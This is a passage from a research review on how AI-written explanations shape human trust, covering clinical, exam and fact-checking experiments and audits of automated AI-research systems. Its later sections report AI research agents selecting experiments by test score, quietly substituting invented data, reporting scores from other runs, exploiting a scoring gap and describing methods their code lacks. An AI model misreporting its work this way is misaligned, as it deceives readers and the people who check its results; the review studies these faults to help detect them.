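The experiment also differed from ordinary practice in several ways. Physicians saw a single photograph, had no medical history, and could not examine or question the patient. GPT-4V is an old model, and the instruction to list only certain criteria probably made its text sound more confident. The physicians were in primary care, not dermatology, so the experiment is not a full test of specialist review. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, which would be welcome only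 if the system deserved it. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports an improvement in accuracy as well.

### An earlier test with a biased model

Clinicians did much worse with a faulty AI in an earlier experiment, where their accuracy had more room to fall. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

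Some vignettes came with advice from a standard model and others with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays. The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

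Most clinicians did not notice the bias. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0 percent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps showed the fault, but clinicians still followed the advice, either because they did not look closely at the coloured areas or because they did not know what to conclude from them.

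Heat maps added little in another test with specialists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it further to 88.5 percent, but that gain was not significant.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which some medical experts followed wrong AI advice. They also cite a dermatology experiment in which a less accurate AI tool, with 47 percent accuracy, widened the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin. When an AI is often wrong and the cases are difficult, physicians may be more vulnerable than they appear in the 2025 figures.

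### Seeing the AI's answer first

A physician can check an AI's explanation against her own independent reading only if she formed that reading before seeing the explanation. Xu and colleagues therefore varied when participants saw the AI's advice in both experiments. Some participants judged each photograph without the advice, then saw it and judged again. The others saw the photograph and the advice together, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

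The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The gaps of 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians were both well within chance. But the preprint's abstract states that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The main support for this is a rise in the share of deferential participants among those who saw the AI first. The rise averaged 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the group that received the text.

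In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu calls this automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's answer too much weight, and says it was visible even among physicians. But dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and help leaves only about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points corresponds to three or four people. The measure also doesn't separate deference from low accuracy.

The researchers recommend asking for the user's own judgement before showing the AI's. This is a sensible precaution, because it records what the person thought before the AI influenced them and makes later changes of mind visible. But the preprint's description of the result as "clear evidence" for this workflow is too strong. Research on older diagnostic aids favours giving advice first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues,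 2026) cites a finding that suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis and did little when they came afterwards. The best order may depend on how often the AI is right, because early advice has more influence whether it is good or bad.

### Radiologists and the format of an explanation

Spitzer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on how the form of an explanation affects specialists. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each radiologist typed in a diagnosis for the same 20 patients, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

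One group of radiologists worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. One group got a short answer with little or no explanation, another got a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and the third got a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues did not correct any errors in the advice. The table of results counts the first item on the list of five as GPT-4's diagnosis.

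| Format of advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning was the best format and the list of five diagnoses was the worst. Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI, and it beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Radiologists who saw the list followed most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

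This result is evidence against the claim that explanations only do harm. The step-by-step text was three times as long as the short answer, and radiologists who read it were more accurate without following noticeably more wrong diagnoses. Overreliance was associated instead with the ranked list of possibilities, a format that doctors use themselves.

It is less certain how much of the benefit came from the explanation, because the formats also changed GPT-4's accuracy. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a short answer and 13 when it listed five diagnoses. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But the advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in all three formats. On those cases, radiologists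 scored 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 percent with the list, 89.6 percent with the short answer and 77.6 percent without AI. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference. Even so, better advice probably explains part of the original gap.

One result fits poorly with their own explanation that visible reasoning lets doctors check whether a diagnosis holds up. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it 90.8 percent of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0 percent if it contained errors. If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty. They may have been comparing the diagnosis with their own reading of the case, much as Xu describes for primary care physicians.

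The example Spitzer and colleagues print shows what such a check can miss. The patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass behind a blind eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. Although the format is called "chain-of-thought", GPT-4's response gives the diagnosis first and then lists reasons, so it reads as a post-hoc explanation. All the patient findings it cites were already in the written description, and nothing in it shows that GPT-4 used the scans.

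GPT-4 gave one of its reasons the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the description it was given contained no laboratory result. It said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. A radiologist who recognised the disease would have agreed with GPT-4's answer and had little reason to notice that the confirmation did not exist.

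## Readers shown one argument, both arguments or the source text

The radiologists could check GPT-4's text against the patient's scans and their own training, but people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar problem often have only its text to judge by. In *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated that situation with exam problems and tested whether readers judge an answer better when the explanation argues both for and against it.

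### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants had enough background to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek R1 answered each problem, and the researchers chose the problems so that four of its answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every right judgement.

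The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it written by GPT-4o-mini, similar to those OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The remaining two groups read post-hoc explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One group read an argument that the answer was correct. The other read a dual explanation, which gives reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

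| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

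The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Its prompt told V3 to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong, just as GPT-4V had to defend the classifier's mistakes in the skin study. An argument written to order should change a reader's mind only if it comes out better for right answers than for wrong ones. In terms of odds:

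odds that the answer is right after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such an argument if the answer is right ÷ chance of such an argument if it is wrong)

If V3 could defend wrong answers as convincingly as right ones, the ratio would be 1 and the text should not change the reader's opinion. The wider gap in the table suggests that the defences of wrong answers were somewhat weaker. But readers who accept more answers of both kinds are responding partly to the mere presence of a good-looking argument.

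A dual explanation gives the reader two arguments to compare. One of the problems asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. V3 argued for the answer by calculating it. Replacing x with −x turns the factor 1/(1 + eˣ) into eˣ/(1 + eˣ), and the two factors add up to 1, so the integral is half the integral of x² cos x over the same range. Integration by parts then gives π²/4 − 2. When arguing against the answer, V3 listed slips that someone might make, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, but identified no mistake in the calculation. An attentive reader can see that these are only general cautions. If R1's answer had been wrong, V3 might have been able to name an actual mistake, which would have made the case against look stronger.

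The results are consistent with this account, since the dual explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7.3. However, Palod and colleagues claim too much when they write that it was the only format to improve discrimination. Readers of the full chain of thought accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as wide as the dual group's. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Every form of explanation lowered "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, from 47.3 percent in the answer-only group to between 40.9 and 43.9 percent. These figures contradict the paper's statement that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

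The groups were also small. Two results favouring the dual explanation were statistically significant in a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between problems. Its readers made more correct judgements than the answer-only group and accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of the one-sided explanation. Neither difference was significant when the researchers compared the raw percentages. They did not run a significance test between the full chain of thought and the answer alone, although the difference in correct judgements between those groups (7.4 points) was as large as that between the dual explanation and the answer alone (7.3).

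The ranking also depends on R1 being right exactly half the time. If readers kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would make the right decision 72 percent of the time with the full chain of thought and 66 percent with the dual explanation. With an AI that was right only 20 percent of the time, the figures would be 52 and 56 percent. The dual explanation leads readers to reject more answers, which does more harm when most answers are right.

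Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they could not, they judged correctly 46.7 percent of the time with the answer alone, 51.2 percent with the one-sided explanation, 56.7 percent with the dual explanation and 58.9 percent with the full chain of thought. These cases are the closest to the situation the experiment set out to study, and they give no reason to prefer the dual explanation to the chain of thought.

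Readers' own ratings would have been a poor guide to these results. Participants said that 83.0 percent of one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 percent of chains of thought, even though V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards from only the question and R1's answer. Participants accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they called the chain of thought helpful and 35.6 percent when they did not. Text that seemed helpful may have persuaded them, but they rated it after judging the answer, so some may have called a chain of thought unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

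### Wikipedia passages and accounts of them

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already tested dual explanations on a task where a source text could settle the question. Each of 80 online participants judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers used facts from Wikipedia and tried to fool the people checking them. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether the claim was true. It judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. That model is long out of date, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between formats is still useful.

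The table gives participants' accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict. The last column is calculated from these figures and shows the gap between how often participants agreed with ChatGPT when it was right and when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, someone who was right on 35 percent of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong must have agreed with it on the other 65 percent.

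| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Dual explanation | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

Across all claims, readers were about equally accurate with explanations (74 percent) and with passages (73 percent), and those who read explanations needed 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, readers of its explanations usually agreed with it. Several readers wrote that an explanation had looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

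Participants who received both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read both. They did not do detectably better overall than people who had only the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, they scored 43 percent, compared with 54 percent for people with the passages alone. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference may be due to chance. The paper also states that adding the passages significantly reduced overreliance, but the reported test of the change in score, from 35 to 43 percent, was not significant, so that difference may also be due to chance.

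The dual explanation significantly reduced overreliance, but it lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 percent on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. In its case for the claim, ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third, and in its case against, it gave the correct rank, fifth. Both cases cited Wikipedia, so a reader without the passage could not tell which was right. In 41.8 percent of the written comments that Si and colleagues analysed, participants had chosen the side that seemed more convincing.

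Nobody in this experiment saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict itself. Some of the 65 percent who followed wrong explanations might also have followed a one-word answer.

For 18.5 percent of the claims, the passages also lacked at least one sentence needed to settle the question. ChatGPT was right on 67.6 percent of those claims, compared with 80.4 percent of the rest, and participants did worse on them too. Reading the source text can show readers that an explanation misrepresents it, but it can't show them a relevant document that the search missed.

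### Extracts that are accurate and still mislead

*Show me the evidence* let all 208 participants open the source documents with a click and varied only the explanation. Participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the language model Qwen2.5-14B gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, based on two documents. One group received no explanation. Another read an explanation of the verdict that summarised or quoted the documents. The third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, built around phrases where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted.

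Explanations did not measurably increase overreliance. Participants accepted 35.5 percent of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 percent with an explanation of the uncertainty. They accepted between 71 and 76 percent of correct verdicts in all three groups. These results do not show that explanations are harmless, because by a rough calculation the data are compatible with the verdict explanation changing acceptance of wrong verdicts by anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 12. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same study as a chapter, so it is not independent confirmation.

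Most participants read the evidence. Of the 208, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. *Show me the evidence* cites an experiment with ordinary web links in which people clicked one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. But explanations replaced some of this reading. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents in 83 percent of cases, compared with 55 to 57 percent for those with one.

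How far an explanation can safely replace the source depends partly on whether it summarises or extracts. A summary restates the source in new words, which can introduce errors, as when ChatGPT gave Torre's rank as third, and someone has to read the source to check it. An extract copies words from the source, so a simple text search can confirm that they appear there, but whoever chooses the extract also decides what to leave out.

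*Show me the evidence* includes an example of this problem, the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The claim came from a meme that misrepresented a longer passage. The passage said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. By leaving out the good site, the meme made the passage look like a case against all windmills.

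Qwen's explanation of its own uncertainty similarly left out words that changed a quotation's meaning. It listed "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as a point of agreement between a document and the claim, but the words came from a headline reporting that a professor had *not* said this. It also listed the fragment "expended to" as agreeing with the claim, which tells a reader almost nothing. A text search would have found both extracts. To catch the misleading quotation, the reader had to open the document and read the whole headline.

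Opening the document does not tell the reader whether it is reliable. The researchers had removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for substitutes. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had numbers and data from respectable sources, although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable.

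### Persuasive and deceptive explanations

Access to the evidence helps less when the evidence can't settle the question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a class, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts, such as the student's study time and absences, and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some participants got no explanation for the prediction. Others read one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

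Accuracy did not change detectably as the text became more persuasive, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall. Participants followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. With mildly persuasive text the increase fell just short of significance, and with extremely persuasive text it was smaller still, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. An unplanned later analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which could explain why accuracy did not rise with it. Because the analysis was unplanned, this finding needs to be tested in another experiment.

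*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison missing from the ChatGPT experiment. The 589 participants each made 20 judgements about true and false news headlines. Some saw an AI system label a headline wrongly without explanation, and others saw a deceptive explanation supporting the wrong label. The deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than the wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. This is good evidence that an explanation can make a wrong verdict more harmful, at least when its content is deceptive.

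Participants gave less credence to logically invalid explanations, and Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise them. In the study by Si and colleagues, 40.7 percent of the people who had only ChatGPT's explanation and correctly rejected it had noticed that it contradicted itself. But checking the logic will not expose a valid argument that rests on an invented fact, and the false statement about Torre's rank contained no contradiction to notice.

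### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what readers could check. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains some of the evidence for its answer, so a reader who couldn't have solved the problem may still be able to follow the algebra and spot a mistake. That may be why every kind of explanation improved discrimination on the exam problems. A reader can't check a sentence about what Wikipedia says from the sentence alone. In *Show me the evidence*, participants could open the documents with a click and already discriminated fairly well without an explanation, with a gap of 37 points, so an explanation had less to add.

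The experiments also measured different things. Si and colleagues compared people who saw explanations with people who had no AI help, which makes the explanations' effect look larger than in studies where the comparison group already saw the AI's verdict. Their participants had to choose between true and false, whereas those in *Show me the evidence* could either use the AI's prediction or "do more research", which let anyone unsure avoid committing to an opinion. Its researchers adopted this choice after a pilot in which people asked to judge a claim true or false mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. So although participants accepted 36 percent of wrong verdicts in one experiment and 65 percent in the other, this does not show that the first group was nearly twice as careful.

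Replacing a one-sided explanation with a dual one reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 58 to 47 percent on the exam problems and from 65 to 44 percent on the Wikipedia claims. It also reduced acceptance of right answers, by 6 and 14 points respectively. The dual explanation seems worth using where errors are serious and no source text exists. Where a source exists, the experiments give no reason to show readers two arguments about it instead of the source itself.

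### Gaps that readers fill themselves

A reader can also draw a conclusion that an explanation never contained. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The explanations were charts and counterfactuals (changes to an application that would have altered the outcome), not fluent prose. For each explanation, the interviewers asked for some information it contained and some it did not.

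Participants generally read the available information correctly. When information was missing, they often assumed some rule about how the explanation worked and used it to construct an answer, without noticing that they had done so. One chart showed how an applicant's score would change if a single feature varied and everything else stayed the same. Participants treated the shape of the curve as a measure of that feature's importance to the decision, which the chart does not show. Readers can confabulate in this way even when the explanation itself is entirely faithful.

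Nine interviews can establish that people make this mistake and give some idea of how they reason their way into it, but not how common it is. Even if the nine had been a random sample and exactly five had made the mistake, the true share of people who make it could plausibly be between about 21 and 86 percent. A random sample of nine would also have a 13 percent chance of missing a habit shared by one person in five. The interviewers deliberately asked for missing information, so participants had more occasions to invent an answer than they might have had on their own.

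Giving the nine participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes they had already made. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when the explanation they are using can't answer their question, says why their inference fails and then offers an explanation that does answer it. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made them significantly better at recognising unsupported inferences. The study used two kinds of chart, so it doesn't show whether a similar warning would work for fluent prose, where omissions are not visible.

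## AI-written research papers checked against their logs and code

A research paper is also an explanation, because it tells readers how a result came about. AI systems can now write papers about experiments they designed and ran. The raw evidence for such a paper is the code the system wrote and the log of what it ran, which readers usually don't see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) investigates what these papers leave out.

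Luo and colleagues examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each takes a description of a research task, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results, all without human help. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the most flattering measure of success, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test score.

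### A task that no model could have memorised

Language models' training data covers most well-known benchmarks, so a high score on one may come from memorization. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sets several conditions, and a row passes only if it meets all of them. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares. The AI system has to develop a program that learns from labelled rows to predict which new rows pass.

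The researchers wrote the rules and generated the rows themselves, so the data could not have been in any model's training set. They also controlled how hard each dataset was and the highest score a legitimate method could reach, so they could measure several of the faults.

### Benchmarks, leaks and measures

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues asked them to pick four of 20 datasets listed under random code names. The systems could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2, however, favoured easy datasets. The easiest fifth made up 47 percent of its choices when it could see previous scores and 18 percent when it could not.

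The test for leaks relied on deliberately wrong labels. If 20 percent of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80 percent. A much higher score means that the program had access to the test labels or that the system tested it on other data. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in 5 of 20 runs, scoring 100 percent in three of them, and Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, by one point.

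The code showed that the systems had tested their programs on part of the dataset or on data they had made up, which some of the papers did not mention. Neither system had used the test data in training. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in a run that scored 66 percent. This was below the run's 70 percent ceiling, so the score did not look suspicious, and only the code revealed the substitution. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper she co-wrote reports that they did not.

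For the third fault, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more credit for rows with more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = (number of different shapes, added up over the rows judged correctly) ÷ (number of different shapes, added up over all rows)

Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more shapes, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Wrong labels on the rows with the most shapes or colours made one measure lower than the other, so a system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 did this deliberately. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. The AI Scientist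 v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

### Choosing an experiment by its test score

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a program on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new cases. Both systems break this rule because the component that picks the most promising experiment has access to the test scores.

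To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which training, validation and test scores all ranked the experiments in the same order. They reversed the order of the test scores only, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The table shows how often each system chose each experiment in 200 trials per condition.

| Rank by training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
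|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of the change could be reasonable caution, since a program that does well in validation and badly on the test may have a real problem. But caution can't justify choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation scores half the time.

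A reader of the paper would not notice that the reported result was the best of several, as this invented example shows. Suppose a system writes five programs, each of which would be right on 70 percent of new rows, and tests each on 1,000 rows. If their errors are independent, luck alone will typically spread the scores to about 68.3, 69.3, 70.0, 70.7 and 71.7 percent. The system writes a paper about the highest-scoring program and presents it as an improvement on an earlier method that scored 70 percent. The program works as described, and anyone who reruns it on the same rows will get 71.7 percent again. Only the log contains the other four scores, which show that the improvement is no larger than luck would produce. With 20 programs, the best score would typically be about 72.7 percent.

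### What an auditor finds with and without the records

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 AI-generated projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
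|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged projects that really are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

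When the auditor also had the logs and code, its precision was about 72 percent and its recall 78 percent, for an F1 score of 0.75. Flagging every project would give an accuracy of 50 percent and an F1 score of 0.67, so the verdicts from the paper alone were nearly useless. By the measure used for human readers, the auditor's discrimination rose from 3 points with the paper alone to 48 with the logs and code.

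Because the auditor was a language model, the experiment shows what information is in the records but missing from the paper, not how well human reviewers would do with the paper or the records. A statistician might well have questioned a perfect score on a hard task without reading the code.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit for some faults. Data leaks hardly ever occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs. They mention no matching edits to the papers, so the papers may have contained no trace of the leaks. Accuracy rose from 53.5 to 70 percent for detecting a fault that the systems committed unprompted, choosing experiments by test score. False alarms would also matter more in practice, where fewer than half of papers may have a given fault. If 10 papers in 100 were faulty, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 8 of them along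 with 27 sound ones.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

Instead of searching the records afterwards, a system can link each claim to its evidence while writing. *ScientistOne*, by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), describes a Google system built on this principle, which they call chain of evidence. Each citation must lead to a real publication, each number to a recorded output, each method description to the code that implements it, and each conclusion to the claims that support it. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes another system with a similar rule, under which a negative result with evidence is valid and a positive result without evidence is not.

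ScientistOne takes its references from a scholarly database instead of the model's memory. While drafting, it tags each factual claim with the file or log line that supports it. A separate component then checks the draft against those sources, and the system rewrites or removes claims that fail. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched their log lines. But the check allows a 5 percent difference, so it would not distinguish 71.7 from 70.

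Meng and colleagues also audited 60 papers from four other systems, alongside the 15 from their own. All five systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same five computer-systems problems. The auditors reran the submitted code to check the scores, looked for code that broke the task's rules, searched for each reference in scholarly databases, and had language models compare each paper's described method with its code. They left three papers per system out of the score check because those scores depended on the hardware.

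| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | References not found | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

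In one paper, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored only 22.79. The higher score came from a different experiment in the system's records. Rerunning the code exposed this error, but it would not expose the 71.7 percent in the invented example, because the submitted program did score that. Meng and colleagues attribute four of the system's seven failures to picking favourable scores. In one of the four, though, the paper reported a lower score than the program earned, so the system may sometimes have just mixed up its experiments.

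A paper can also report a nearly correct score while describing a method that its code does not implement. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311 on a scheduling problem, within about 3 percent of the rerun. It credited a system called STAR, which it said encoded conflicts as bits and used a quick estimate of cost instead of a full simulation, but the code did neither. AutoResearchClaw writes the paper in a separate stage that has no information about how the program works.

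Google developed ScientistOne and ran the audit, so the comparison needs some caution. Meng and colleagues had to adapt the rival systems to the benchmark, and they blame most of the rule-breaking by The AI Scientist v2 on its poor fit with the benchmark. They also built ScientistOne to meet the standard that the audit measures. ScientistOne's lead over the best rival on any single check is small, but no rival did well on all four checks.

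The audit also missed a fault in ScientistOne's own code. One program rearranged columns of data to exploit a gap in the scoring, but only one of the five AI judges flagged this, and the rule required a majority. In another ScientistOne paper, the text described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement, uses the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems got wrong.

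Human reviewers confirmed the failures that the first three checks flagged, but nobody measured how many the audit missed. The reference check confirms that a publication exists but not that it supports the claim citing it. Meng and colleagues have posted 21 of the system's papers with their code, so outsiders can look for further problems.

### Papers judged by the researchers who knew the question

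A paper can pass all of these checks and still be bad research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days per question, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

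The reviewers were specialists from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Toronto who had spent months on the same questions. They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers and were co-authors of the evaluation, so they may have been harsher than a neutral referee.

Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. It had dropped its more marketable claims when the results did not support them, and it supplied code to reproduce every result. The records therefore showed none of the faults that Luo and colleagues looked for, and the problem was the agent's judgement.

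One research question was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model differs from the data it learned from. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had already objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out others. But it raised this among many minor objections, and the agent responded to such criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

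The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected every paper it was given. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failings, but two questions are too few to judge AI research in general.

### Issues that people raised and AI reviewers missed

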